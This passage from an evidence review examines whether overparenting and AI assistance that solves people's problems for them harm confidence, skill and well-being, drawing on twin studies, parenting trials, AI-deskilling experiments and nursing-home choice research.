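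The heritability of the mothers' control was 0.63, because mothers treated identical twins more alike than fraternal twins. A mother has the same genes whichever twin she is drawing with, so something the children had inherited must have affected how much their mothers took over. The overlap between the children's high anxiety and maternal control was also mainly genetic. The researchers concluded that anxious children had probably prompted their mothers to take control.

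The study is good evidence that children shape the way their parents treat them, but it isn't proof that control does no harm. Suppose a child inherits clumsy hands, the mother keeps seizing the knobs, and this makes the child anxious. Anxiety and control would then share genetic influences even though the control caused the anxiety. The study was also limited to eight-year-olds doing one task in front of observers, which is very different from a parent choosing a student's courses.

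Another design compares children with their parents and their parents' twins. If a mother has an identical twin sister, her child is as closely related genetically to the aunt as to the mother, but grows up with the mother. So if the child resembles the mother more than the aunt, living with her probably matters. *The Intergenerational Transmission of Anxiety* used this design with 871 pairs of Swedish twins and their adolescent children. In the families of identical twins, the child's anxiety had a correlation of 0.20 with the parent's and 0.11 with the aunt's or uncle's. In the families of fraternal twins, the correlation with the aunt's or uncle's was 0.02. The researchers found significant transmission through the environment and no significant transmission through genes, although they note that the study had little power to detect genetic effects.

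This weakens the idea that anxious parents have anxious children only because of shared genes. But the Swedish study measured how anxious the parents were, not how much they protected their children. An anxious father might pass on his fear by hovering or by letting his daughter see him panic about spiders. *Parental Overprotection and Locus of Control* found that overprotection statistically explained part of the link between mothers' and children's anxiety, but not between fathers' and children's. Hovering is therefore a plausible way for mothers, at least, to pass on anxiety.

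An effect of living together can also run from child to parent. Ahmadzadeh and colleagues pooled six publications that controlled for shared genes and found a correlation of 0.13 between parents' anxiety and their children's emotional problems at about the same time, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. They caution that the correlation could include effects of children on parents. One way to check is to study adoptive families, in which parents and children share no genes. *Child anxiety symptoms affect mothers via an environmental mechanism*, a summary published by ACAMH, a British association for child and adolescent mental health, describes one such study, in which anxiety seemed to spread from child to mother and from father to child.

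None of these genetic studies examined college students whose parents solve their problems. They make reverse causation more plausible but don't rule out an effect of parenting, and they don't show how large any such effect would be at age twenty.

### Parents who learn to step back

Trials that change what parents do are the best evidence that parental help can keep a child anxious. Most of them target family accommodation, in which parents change their own behavior so that a child can avoid anxiety. Accommodation overlaps with overparenting but is not quite the same. *Supportive parenting can reduce child's anxiety* (2019), a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, gives the examples of a parent who sleeps beside a child with separation anxiety and a parent who stops inviting guests because the child fears company. Accommodation may calm the child at the time, but it can also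 keep the child from learning to cope.

Eli Lebowitz, a psychologist at the Yale Child Study Center, developed the program Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions, or SPACE. Parents work with a therapist to identify their accommodations, choose which ones to reduce and plan how to do it. They also learn to respond supportively to the child's fear and to express confidence that the child can cope.

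*Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety* (Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in which 124 children aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders were randomly assigned to one of two treatments. The parents of 64 children took part in SPACE, and those children never met the therapist. The other 60 children had cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), the standard talking treatment, in which a therapist teaches the child ways to handle worry. Each treatment lasted 12 weekly sessions.

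SPACE was "noninferior" to CBT, meaning it was not worse by more than a margin the researchers had set. Evaluators who didn't know which treatment a child had received judged that 87.5 percent of the children in the SPACE group and 75.5 percent in the CBT group improved significantly, according to the journal's press release on Newswise, *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior*.

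Because the therapist worked only with the parents, anything SPACE did for the children had to reach them through their parents. That makes it hard to believe that parents merely react to a child's anxiety. But the trial had no untreated group, so some of the improvement may have come from the passage of time. The case that SPACE worked therefore depends on comparing it with CBT, an established treatment. SPACE also teaches parents to tell their children they can manage, so we can't tell whether any benefit came from that or from the parents no longer rescuing them.

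The CBT group's results suggest that a child's anxiety may affect the parenting. Parents in that group received only information about their child's therapy, but their accommodation fell too. The simplest explanation is that parents do less for a child who is less afraid. Accommodation fell further in the SPACE group, yet anxiety fell by a similar amount in both groups, so the children's improvement did not depend simply on how much their parents reduced accommodation.

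Other trials have been less encouraging. Adding parent training to a child's CBT has not improved the short-term results, according to *A Qualitative Study of Participant Feedback on an Acceptance and Commitment Therapy Group-Based Intervention* (2026). Perhaps children who are already learning to face their fears gain little more when their parents also change. In *Tele-SPACE*, mothers of 50 anxious children took the course in groups by video, and the children's anxiety fell. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of that was due to the course.

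The Yale team has also adapted SPACE for parents of adults. The trial of this version is the smallest, but it is the most relevant to a prediction about grown people. Berger, Silverman and Lebowitz (2024), in *Preliminary Randomized Controlled Trial of the Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions*, studied what clinicians call "failure to launch", meaning adults who don't work, study or live independently, although they have no diagnosed disability that would explain it. According to the trial's registration, Yale University's *Parental Guidance for Failure to Launch*, each adult child had lived with their parents for at least six months without studying and without working more than 10 hours a week. The researchers excluded people with psychosis, autism, addiction or a disabling injury.

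MDedge's *New hope for adult children with 'failure to launch' syndrome* (2023) describes a trial with the parents of 40 adults who met the criteria for failure to launch. The adults' average age was 23.5, and one in five was a woman. The researchers randomly assigned the parents to either about 15 sessions of the adapted program or a 13-week waiting list. The parents in the program learned to see the problem as anxiety rather than bad character, to spot their own accommodations, and to show confidence in their adult child without making demands. Afterwards, about 60 percent of the adult children in the treated families no longer met the criteria, while all of those in the waiting-list families still did.

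That is a striking difference, even for a small trial, and time alone can't explain it. It is less clear whether the adult children felt better. MDedge reports that parents saw no change in their children's anxiety, though Berger noted that parents of isolated adults may not know how anxious their children are. The published article, however, reports that symptom severity fell. The criteria for the main outcome include living at home without a job, so a parent who withdraws support might push an adult child out of the category without making him any less unhappy. Parents who had just finished 15 sessions of training may also have been inclined to see progress.

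The SPACE trial selected families of children with anxiety disorders, and the other trial selected families of adults who were stuck at home. Reducing accommodation may help such people because avoiding what they fear keeps them afraid. That doesn't mean that accommodation caused the fear, or that a small amount of it would do much harm.

An ordinary student whose father proofreads her job applications may have no anxiety for his help to maintain, so she might not become less anxious if he stepped back. A more relevant trial would recruit ordinary families of first-year students, train half of the parents to leave more problems to their children, and follow the students' anxiety and self-efficacy for a year or two.

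### How much of the correlation may be causal

Nobody has directly measured how much of the correlation between overparenting and depression is caused by the parenting, so any number is a guess. The pooled correlation is about 0.15. Some of that comes from troubled children drawing more help, since Leung's correlations are as strong from child to parent as from parent to child, and the twin study also supports this. Some probably comes from students rating their parents and themselves in the same mood. In the Hong Kong reports, the total effect on mood after four weeks was close to zero, and the upper end of its interval was only 0.038 points of extra negative mood per extra point of hovering.

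It seems reasonable to guess that, for ordinary students, a third or less of the correlation is causal. That would be about 0.05 at most, or a quarter of one percent of the variation in depression. The trials suggest that parental help has a larger effect on young people who are already anxious or highly dependent, but they don't give a figure comparable to a correlation.

The figure of 0.05 may be too low, because comparisons within a family can detect only the effect of changes in hovering. If a mother has solved every problem for her son since he was five, her help hardly varies from one fortnight to the next, and whatever it has done to him is part of his own average, which the method removes. Superintelligent care would be just as constant, and would last for decades. The trials don't measure the effect of constant help either, because they track what happens in the months after long-standing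 help declines. Premise 1 is therefore weakly supported for the ordinary range of parental help, better supported for people who already have a problem, and largely untested for constant help.

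## What happens when someone else solves the problem

Suppose a nineteen-year-old receives a tuition bill that charges her twice for the same course. She starts drafting an email to the finance office. Her father sees her struggling with it, phones the office and gets the extra charge removed. Her bill is now correct, but she hasn't practiced disputing a bill or found out that she could. She may not try to fix the next mistake an office makes.

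If overparenting does cause harm, this is one way it could happen. Because her father made the phone call, the daughter missed both the practice that would have made her better at disputing bills and the success that would have made her more confident that she can. Skill and confidence can decline separately, for instance when someone gets worse at something without noticing. The parenting studies measured self-efficacy, which is a person's confidence in their ability, not the ability itself.

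### Mastery experience

The psychologist Albert Bandura, who introduced the concept of self-efficacy in 1977, thought that people form it from several kinds of evidence: their own successes and failures, the successes and failures of people like them, encouragement or discouragement from others, and their interpretation of bodily signs, such as a racing heart before an exam. He considered the first kind, which he called mastery experience, the strongest because it is the most direct evidence of what a person can do.

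In his account, self-efficacy in turn affects how much effort people make and how long they persist when something is hard. A student who doubts herself can therefore give up sooner, succeed less often as a result, and then have more reason to doubt herself.

Bandura also thought that people gain little confidence from successes they credit to outside help. The daughter with the tuition bill could watch many problems turn out well and become no surer of herself. He argued that people who have known only easy successes expect quick results and lose heart at the first setback, so some struggle is useful. But he thought an occasional failure does little harm to someone who has often succeeded. If the same is true of an occasional rescue, a forty-year-old who has disputed dozens of bills has much less to lose when someone else makes one phone call for her than a student facing her first bill.

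### Does self-efficacy connect helicopter parenting to distress?

Reed, Duncan and colleagues (2016), in *Helicopter Parenting and Emerging Adult Self-Efficacy*, looked for this pathway in a survey of 461 students at a large university in the southeastern United States. Helicopter parenting was indirectly linked to anxiety, depression, life satisfaction and physical health through self-efficacy. It had no direct link with well-being once the researchers accounted for self-efficacy.

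That is what one would expect if parents' rescues lowered their children's self-efficacy and low self-efficacy then made them anxious and depressed. But a one-time survey can't show that things happened in this order. If self-efficacy (*S*) accounts for the whole link between helicopter parenting (*H*) and depression (*D*), the correlations should satisfy

$$r_{HD} = r_{HS} \times r_{SD}$$

The same equation holds if depressed students lose confidence and so get more help, or if long-standing self-doubt causes both the depression and the help. These explanations fit the three correlations equally well, so surveying more students would not distinguish between them.

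Self-efficacy's possible share of the link between helicopter parenting and depression can also be estimated roughly from the equation. In the meta-analyses, helicopter parenting had an average correlation of −0.15 with general self-efficacy and, on the safer estimate, 0.15 with depression. Self-efficacy could account for the whole link only if its correlation with depression were −1, which would make the two questionnaires interchangeable. If that correlation were −0.5, self-efficacy would account for 0.075, or half the link. These averages come from different sets of studies, and random error in the questionnaires makes self-efficacy look less important than it is. Still, some of the link probably has nothing to do with self-efficacy. Reed and colleagues could have missed a direct link, since a survey of 461 people would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.10 about two times in five.

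The fortnightly reports from Hong Kong students are better evidence about whether hovering or lower competence comes first. In those reports, the dip in competence after extra hovering was tiny and could have been due to chance.

### Children whose puzzles an adult finished

Experiments can establish the order of cause and effect because the researchers decide who gets help. Michele Berger's *Children persist less when parents take over* (2021) describes two that Julia Leonard and Allyson Mackey of the University of Pennsylvania ran with young children.

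The research began with an observational study of 34 children. Parents rated their child's persistence, then worked on hard puzzles with the child while researchers noted how often the parent took over by placing the pieces. Children whose parents took over more were rated less persistent. Mackey recognized that this proved little about cause, since impatient parents may have impatient children.

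In the first experiment, Leonard and Mackey randomly assigned 90 children aged 4 and 5 to three groups. In two of the groups, an adult showed the child how to solve a block puzzle and then asked the child to solve new ones. In the taking-over group, the adult finished the puzzle for the child. In the teaching group, the adult helped the child work out the solution without touching the pieces. Children in both groups received their kind of help twice, while children in the baseline group received neither kind. Every child then got a wooden box with something rattling inside. The researchers had glued it shut to see how long each child would keep trying to open it.

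According to Mackey, children in the taking-over group persisted "far less" than those in the other two groups. The baseline children had no teaching and still tried longer than the taking-over group, so teaching alone can't explain the gap, and taking over must have discouraged children.

Lost practice can't explain the result, because no amount of skill could have opened the box. Mackey thinks that an adult who takes over tells the child, in effect, "I don't think you can do it". She also suggests that a child whose parents do her math may learn that she doesn't have to do it herself. The first lesson lowers self-efficacy, but the second doesn't necessarily, since a child may be sure she could do something and still wait for an adult to do it. Either lesson could make a child put the box down early, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

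The second experiment tested whether adults can take over without discouraging a child. In a pilot, the researchers had tried explaining that they were in a hurry, which went badly. They then randomly assigned 60 children to two groups. An adult stepped in after ten seconds in both groups, but in one she first announced that it was her turn. The children who heard this persisted a little longer, though not significantly. Taking a turn doesn't imply that the child is incapable, so if that implication caused all of the discouragement, the announcement should have helped a good deal. But with only about 30 children in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

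Mackey said that she would like to know whether the finding extends to interactions between adults.

### Adults who lost an AI assistant

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on adults, with an AI assistant as the helper. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three randomized experiments.

In the first experiment, 354 people did 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3, and then three test problems. People in the AI group could use a GPT-5 chat assistant for the first 12. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, although participants knew it would be unavailable for some problems. The control group did all 15 problems alone. Participants could skip problems, and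 neither skipping nor answering wrongly affected their pay.

The table shows how the two groups did on the test problems in each experiment, when nobody had the assistant.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
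| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues counted skipped problems as unsolved, so part of each gap in solve rates comes from people who didn't try. But in the first experiment, the AI group solved about 71 percent of the problems they attempted, compared with about 83 percent for the control group.

The first experiment has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. To remove people who couldn't do basic fractions, they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but such people in the AI group could pass by copying the assistant's answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. This differential attrition left the AI group with more weak members than the control group, so the AI group would have done worse on the test even if the assistant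 had had no effect.

By a rough calculation, if the excluded people could not have solved any of the test problems, including them would put the control group at about 54 percent and the AI group at about 55 percent, eliminating the gap. If they could have solved a quarter of the problems, the figures would be about 61 and 56 percent.

A gap of about five points is close to the result of the second experiment, which fixed the flaw. Liu and colleagues gave 667 people three easy fraction problems before anyone had an assistant, and excluded only those who solved none of them or failed the attention check. This removed 12 percent of the AI group and 13 percent of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions and took it away before the test, so that both groups lost something from their screens. The AI group solved 71 percent of the test problems and the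 control group solved 77 percent, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The difference in skipping was not significant. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, the AI group solved 78 percent of the test problems and the control group solved 85 percent.

Two details of the second experiment may have helped the control group. The instructions encouraged control participants to use pen and paper and take their time, but gave the AI group no such advice. People who had already been working on paper may have had an advantage in the test. One of the three test problems also exactly repeated an earlier one, which gave an advantage to anyone who had worked it out by hand, so some of the gap may reflect memory of that problem.

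The third experiment used reading questions like those on the SAT, an American college admission test. Participants answered five questions with or without the assistant, then three without it. The AI group scored 13 points lower and skipped more often, and this time the difference in skipping was significant. Liu and colleagues also counted answers given in under five seconds as skips, because nobody could have read the text that fast. This experiment was the smallest, and its control group also received advice to take their time.

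The evidence that people do worse after losing the assistant is fairly good, although the best estimate for fractions is about 6 points, not 17. The evidence that they give up more is weaker, because the effect was clear only in the experiment with the attrition problem and the small reading experiment.

### Asking for answers or for hints

At the end of the second experiment, about 61 percent of the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers, 27 percent said they had asked for hints or clarification, and 12 percent said they hadn't used it. On the test, those who had asked for answers solved 65 percent of the problems, those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, and those who hadn't used it solved 89 percent.

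This fits the idea that people lose most when someone else does all the work. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison isn't randomized. People who never used it did all the problems alone, just like the control group, but scored 12 points higher on the test, most likely because keen or skilled people turn down help. The people who asked for answers might score 12 points below the control group because they were less keen or skilled to begin with. Liu and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups beforehand, but they tested this with only three easy problems, which can't measure skill or motivation well.

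Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a randomized comparison of nearly 1,000 students in the ninth to eleventh grades at a high school in Turkey, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students had four 90-minute math sessions in the fall of 2023, covering about 15 percent of the semester's curriculum. One group practiced with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another used a version that had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, and a control group had only textbooks and notes.

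Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better than the control group during practice, but 17 percent worse on the exam that followed, which they took without AI. Bastani and colleagues concluded that these students had used the chatbot as a "crutch". The loss largely disappeared among students whose chatbot tutor gave hints. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the difference can't be due to keener students choosing hints.

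Still, the tutor's students did no better on the exam than students who had no AI. The hints avoided a loss but did not add to what students learned from working alone. A later section covers whether designers could build help that does more.

### Newer experiments disagree

The closest attempt to repeat Liu's result did not clearly succeed. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) gave fraction problems to 704 British adults aged 18 to 80. They had preregistered the prediction that people who practiced with an assistant would do worse on a test without it. Those people solved 62 percent of the test problems and people who practiced alone solved 65 percent, which was not a significant difference.

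This is weak evidence that the harm is absent. Only 137 people had the plain assistant and 146 had none, and the researchers had planned the sample to detect an effect 1.5 times as large as the one in Liu's second experiment. A rough calculation from the averages gives a range from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 5, which includes the earlier loss of 6.

Maier and colleagues suggest that the design of their assistant may explain the weaker result. It gave a complete answer only to people who asked for one, and fewer than 40 percent did. Maier and colleagues also told participants beforehand that the test would measure what they could do without the assistant, which gave them a reason to practice. Among participants who had an assistant, those who more often asked for complete answers did worse on the test, but again they had chosen to ask, so asking may not have caused their lower scores.

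Other experiments have found no harm, or even a benefit. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 American undergraduates spent up to 35 minutes learning about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and writing an essay on it. Students could use AI in half the classroom sessions. On a test immediately afterwards, without AI, the students who had been free to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though chance could plausibly explain a gap of that size. Students from the AI sessions broke the rules of the first test more often, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of the early gain. No student broke the rules a week later.

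Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other studies of AI and learning and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29. Many studies in this field test tutors that restrict or structure the help, so the average doesn't show what happens when an AI solves people's problems for them.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which people who had used an AI assistant did no worse after losing it. Participants with less education did slightly better than similar people who had never had it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people playing a board game averaged 27 of 64 discs in a round with an AI's help and 22 without it. The help gave them no reliable advantage in later rounds, and players who did better with it tended to do worse without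 it (correlation −0.31).

These results may differ because of what the AI replaced. Liu's assistant could do the same work the test required of participants. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the AI mostly explained things to students, and they used some of the time they saved on writing to read and search. Only 9 percent of those who used AI used it solely to do the work for them. Their first essays were much better than those of students without AI, but their essays a week later were no better.

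Contractor and Reyes identified six experiments that randomly steered some learners toward using the same AI tool in a way that left more of the work to them, for instance through a tutor that withheld answers. In four of the six, including Bastani's, these learners did better on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. The evidence that solving people's problems for them deprives them of practice is therefore stronger than the conflicting averages suggest, because some of it comes from experiments in which people did not choose how to use the AI.

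Time may be an important part of the explanation. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months, in which those who adopted AI got higher homework scores but lower scores on closed-book exams. According to Contractor and Reyes, students who finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the loss, while AI users did as well as other students if they spent as long on their homework. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform and found that generative AI had reduced both study time on math problems and what students learned from them. These results would make sense if learning from practice depends on the time spent on a problem, but researchers did not assign anyone to use AI in either study, and students who rush their homework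 may differ in other ways too.

Most of these people were learning something, whereas a superintelligence would also look after adults who already have many skills. The evidence about such adults is thinner. Maier and colleagues cite a study in which experienced doctors, after months of working with AI, detected fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without it. The study was observational, so something else that changed over those months may explain the drop. In an experiment that Contractor and Reyes cite, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps experts can learn from a finished answer because they can see how it was made, but still lose a skill they stop using.

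### Whether people lose confidence as well as skill

In Bandura's account, the daughter with the tuition bill gives up next time because she doubts herself. Liu and colleagues suggest two other reasons people might give up after losing an assistant. An assistant that finishes tasks in seconds may change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels like more effort. People who rarely work alone may also never find out what they can do. The second idea is close to Bandura's, but Liu and colleagues didn't measure self-efficacy, so their results don't show whether participants doubted themselves or just found fractions tedious.

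Other AI experiments suggest that people keep their confidence. Maier and colleagues report that the Turkish students who did worse on the exam after using the ordinary chatbot did not notice that it had set them back. In Maier and colleagues' own experiment, participants predicted how many test problems they would solve, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between those who had practiced with AI and those who hadn't. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, undergraduates who had AI felt about as skilled as those without it, a difference of 0.06 on a 0-to-10 scale.

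The adults in these experiments apparently did not come to doubt themselves, which is an important gap in the analogy with overparenting. If lost practice leads to anxiety and depression by lowering self-efficacy, that self-doubt has to occur. The adults may be worse off in another way, since someone who doesn't notice she is losing a skill has no reason to practice it. But that would be a loss of competence, and the parenting studies are mostly about distress. Perhaps people would start to doubt themselves later, after failing at something without help.

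People may also doubt themselves before they get help. Maier and colleagues found that people with less confidence in their ability to do fractions without AI asked for complete answers more often. For each extra point of confidence, the odds of requesting the answer to a given problem fell by about two thirds. An unsure student who lets her father handle her bills may be doing the same thing. In both cases, the least confident people get the least practice, which could widen the original difference in confidence even if the help did not cause it.

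### Comparing the children with the adults

In the experiments with children, the adult finished the child's puzzle without being asked, as an overparenting father might. Liu's assistant gave answers only on request, so the adults who copied them had chosen to. Taking over uninvited can make a child feel that someone doubts her, but a person who asks an assistant for an answer has no reason to feel that. This may be why the adults stayed confident, though the researchers who studied the children didn't report measuring confidence.

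The tests also measured different things. Leonard and Mackey gave children a new task that skill couldn't help with, so they measured only willingness to try. Liu's test problems were of the same kind as the practice problems, so people could do badly because they lacked practice, didn't bother, or both. The experiments with children are better evidence that taking over discourages people, and the ones with adults are better evidence that it deprives them of practice.

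Both sets of experiments were short. Children had their puzzles finished for them twice, adults used the assistant for about a quarter of an hour, and both groups took their tests right after the help ended. The children might have been as eager as ever the next morning, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect they found lasts for hours or days.

Both designs also measure how people cope after the help has stopped, using the glued box and the last three fractions. Coping alone would matter less if a caregiver never left.

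In all of these experiments, people faced the problem before anyone solved it. A caregiver who solved problems in advance would get the finance office to correct the bill before the daughter opened it. She would have no reason to think anyone doubted her, so the discouragement Leonard and Mackey found might not occur. But she would still get no practice at disputing bills, and she might not know she had missed the chance.

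## When help is felt as control and when it is felt as support

When the father got the extra charge removed from his daughter's tuition bill, she missed some practice. If she had already disputed a dozen bills, she would have lost no skill when he phoned the finance office. But she might still have resented the call, either because she wanted to decide how to handle the mistake or because she thought he didn't trust her to handle it. If overparenting harms people mainly by making them feel overruled or distrusted, keeping them skilled would not prevent the harm.

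Losing a choice and feeling doubted often go together, but a parent can cause one without the other. If a student's father offers to phone the finance office about her bill, she keeps the choice but may wonder why he thinks she needs help. If he sorts out both his children's bills because he knows someone in the office, she has no reason to feel doubted, but she had no say.

### Control and autonomy support

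In self-determination theory, how much help people get matters less than whether they can still act by their own choice. Help counts as autonomy support when it leaves the choice and the work with the person helped. Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues (2023) report in *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences* that people who get such support feel heard, respected and empowered. Control includes coercion and punishment, but also ignoring what someone says or wants, so a loving parent can be controlling without making threats.

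When a daughter has trouble with a bill, her father supports her autonomy by asking what she has tried and what she wants to do next. If he instead announces that he has dealt with it, he is controlling her, however kindly he means it. If he takes no interest, he is doing neither, since leaving people alone doesn't in itself support their autonomy.

Researchers measure support and control with separate sets of statements, and a parent can score high on both. A mother may discuss her son's degree with him, explain her own view and accept his decision, but also choose where he lives and track his phone. She may even combine support and control on the same question, by listening carefully and then overruling him. A questionnaire about her general behavior would show high levels of both.

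Bradshaw and colleagues use the term autonomous reliance for willingly accepting support. They cite evidence that children rely on their parents more willingly when they feel that their parents support their autonomy. Researchers have found similar patterns in romantic couples and best friends. If this is right, a parent who does not take over may help more often than one who does, because the child is happier to ask.

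### The same parenting, seen differently

In *Helicopter parenting through the lens of reddit*, Keerthigha, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied how people describe parents they resent in 713 posts from a Reddit forum about helicopter parents. They used a topic model, which groups words that tend to appear together, and identified four themes from the groups: where hovering happens, lost control over college decisions, invaded privacy, and interference with family and romantic relationships. They suggest that excessive restrictions may imply that parents lack faith in their children's ability to cope alone.

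That is weak evidence that help can feel like an insult. The themes depend on how the researchers read the word lists, and all four lists include "mom", "time" and "friend". People also seek out a forum like this because they are unhappy with their parents, so the posts can show what the resentment is about but not how common it is.

Hwang, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Can helicopter parenting be beneficial for parent–child relationships?*, got very different results from a survey of students in their classes, 441 at one American university and 217 at one South Korean university. The students rated each parent on five statements: that the parent makes important decisions for them, settles their disputes with roommates or friends, deals with their employers or professors, solves any crisis they have, and looks for jobs or other opportunities for them.

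Hwang and colleagues then used latent class analysis, which groups people by their pattern of answers, and found three profiles of parents in both countries. In the "weak" profile, students were unlikely to report more than slight involvement on any statement. In the "managed" profile, parents tended to make decisions for students, solve their crises and look for opportunities for them, but to stay out of their quarrels with friends and dealings with professors. In the "strong" profile, parents tended to do all five.

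The study measured how close the students felt to each parent, on a scale from 1 to 6. The table shows how much closer students with "managed" and "strong" parents felt than students with "weak" ones, after adjusting for factors such as the student's age and the parents' income.

| Profile | US mothers | US fathers | Korean mothers | Korean fathers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed | +0.50 | +0.63 | +0.56 | +0.90 |
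| Strong | +0.43 | +0.78 | +0.73 | +1.22 |

All eight differences were statistically significant, ranging from about 0.4 to 1 standard deviation. Hwang and colleagues had predicted the opposite for "strong" parents. Closeness did not differ significantly between the "managed" and "strong" profiles, so students showed no sign of feeling more distant from parents who also dealt with their friends and professors.

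Hwang and colleagues suspect that students see very low involvement as neglect. That would fit self-determination theory, because the "weak" profile probably combines parents who respect their children's choices with parents who don't care. But a poor relationship may also lead parents to withdraw, as they point out, which would again be reverse causation. Affectionate parents may also do more of everything, including things their children don't need. And the "strong" profile is not very extreme, since an answer of "moderately" counted as high.

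Hwang and colleagues didn't measure anxiety, mood or self-efficacy, and a student who feels close to her mother can still be more anxious because of her. They do cite a Korean study of something nearer to well-being, in which young people with helicopter parents had an easier transition to adulthood, apparently because they felt their parents gave them money and psychological stability. This agrees with the slightly positive pooled link between overparenting and life satisfaction in non-Western samples.

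### What culture might explain

Hwang and colleagues describe a common explanation for such differences. Confucian tradition in Korea makes parental control seem natural, so students may see a mother's decisions as a continuation of how she raised them. American parents tend to emphasize independence more, so their children may see the same decisions as interference.

This explanation could mean that culture affects whether a parent's behavior feels controlling, or that it affects how much it hurts to feel controlled. Self-determination theorists favor the first version, because they think everyone needs autonomy. On their view, a Korean student who agrees that her mother should choose her courses has lost nothing, but a Korean student who feels controlled would suffer as much as an American one. Researchers could test which version is right by asking students in both countries what their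 parents do, how controlled they feel and how distressed they are. Hwang and colleagues asked only about the parents' behavior.

Even so, their results don't fit either version well. Among Korean students, 79 percent said it was at least moderately true that their mothers made important decisions for them, compared with 53 percent of American students. The two groups reported similar levels of crisis-solving (65 percent of Koreans and 62 percent of Americans). If Americans took this kind of involvement as an intrusion, they should have felt less close to "strong" parents, but they felt closer. The gap in closeness was larger for Korean fathers than for American ones, but by a rough calculation that difference could easily be due to chance. The students also came from only two private universities, which is a small sample of two cultures.

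### Choice and responsibility in a nursing home

Young adults can often limit their parents' help, for instance by not answering the phone. Nursing-home residents are a better test of what near-total care does to adults. Many of them ran households for decades, but staff may now decide when they wake, eat and wash.

The best-known experiment is by the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), they proposed that nursing home residents are often in poor condition partly because they have almost no decisions to make, and that the damage might be reversible. They tested this on two floors of a home in Connecticut. The administrator gave a talk on each floor, stressing the residents' responsibility for themselves on one and the staff's responsibility for them on the other.

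The first floor's residents also got real choices. They could decide how to arrange their furniture (*Flipping Patients and Frames*), where to meet guests and what activities to do (Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness*, 2010). Each had a plant to look after, while the staff watered the plants of residents on the other floor.

The residents with more responsibility became more alert and active than the others and had a greater sense of well-being. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* gives the happiness ratings of the 45 residents who provided them, one week before the talk and three weeks after it. The average rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the floor with more responsibility and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the other floor. The difference was small but statistically significant.

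Langer and Rodin had no group that heard neither talk, so some of the difference may come from harm done by the talk about the staff's responsibility. That would be interesting, because a benevolent superintelligence might give people much the same message. The experiment also combined a talk, several choices and a plant, so we can't tell whether choice or responsibility made the difference. Looking after a plant, which is not really a choice, may have helped by making residents feel useful.

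Eighteen months later, Langer and Rodin found that the benefits had lasted, judging by nurses' ratings and measures of health. They also reported that 7 of the 47 residents on the floor with more responsibility had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the other floor. This result, which made the study famous, contained an error.

The researchers reported a z-score of 3.14 for the difference in deaths. A z-score measures how far a result is from what we would expect by chance alone. If the treatment had no effect, a z-score of 3.14 or more in either direction would occur about once in 600 such experiments. In a correction published in 1978, they changed the z-score to 1.73, which would occur about once in 12, and called the result "only marginally significant". Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, concludes that there was no true effect on mortality. That goes too far, because a real benefit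 could also produce a z-score of 1.73. With 20 deaths among 91 people, the experiment was too small to tell whether the treatment had an effect.

McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month’s LeadingAge conference?* reports that the psychologist James Coyne found 848 citations of the plant study but only six of its correction. Harvard Magazine was still repeating the claim about longer lives in 2010.

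The other results are open to doubt as well. Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors, not individual residents, to the two treatments. They chose floors with similar residents, but each floor may have had its own staff, and a kinder or more energetic team on one of them could have produced the whole difference. The World Database of Happiness has no happiness ratings for about half of the residents. But Tollefsrud (2014) quotes an email from a psychology teacher who reread both papers, saw no serious errors, and noted that the raters didn't know which treatment people had received. The teacher added that the question of replication remained.

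### Later evidence from residential care

*Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* reports a later test with only 28 residents. Half heard a message about personal control and got more opportunities to exercise it, while the other half heard about the home's commitment to caring for them. The first group felt more competent and had higher self-esteem. One would expect this result from the parenting studies, but the sample is too small to settle much.

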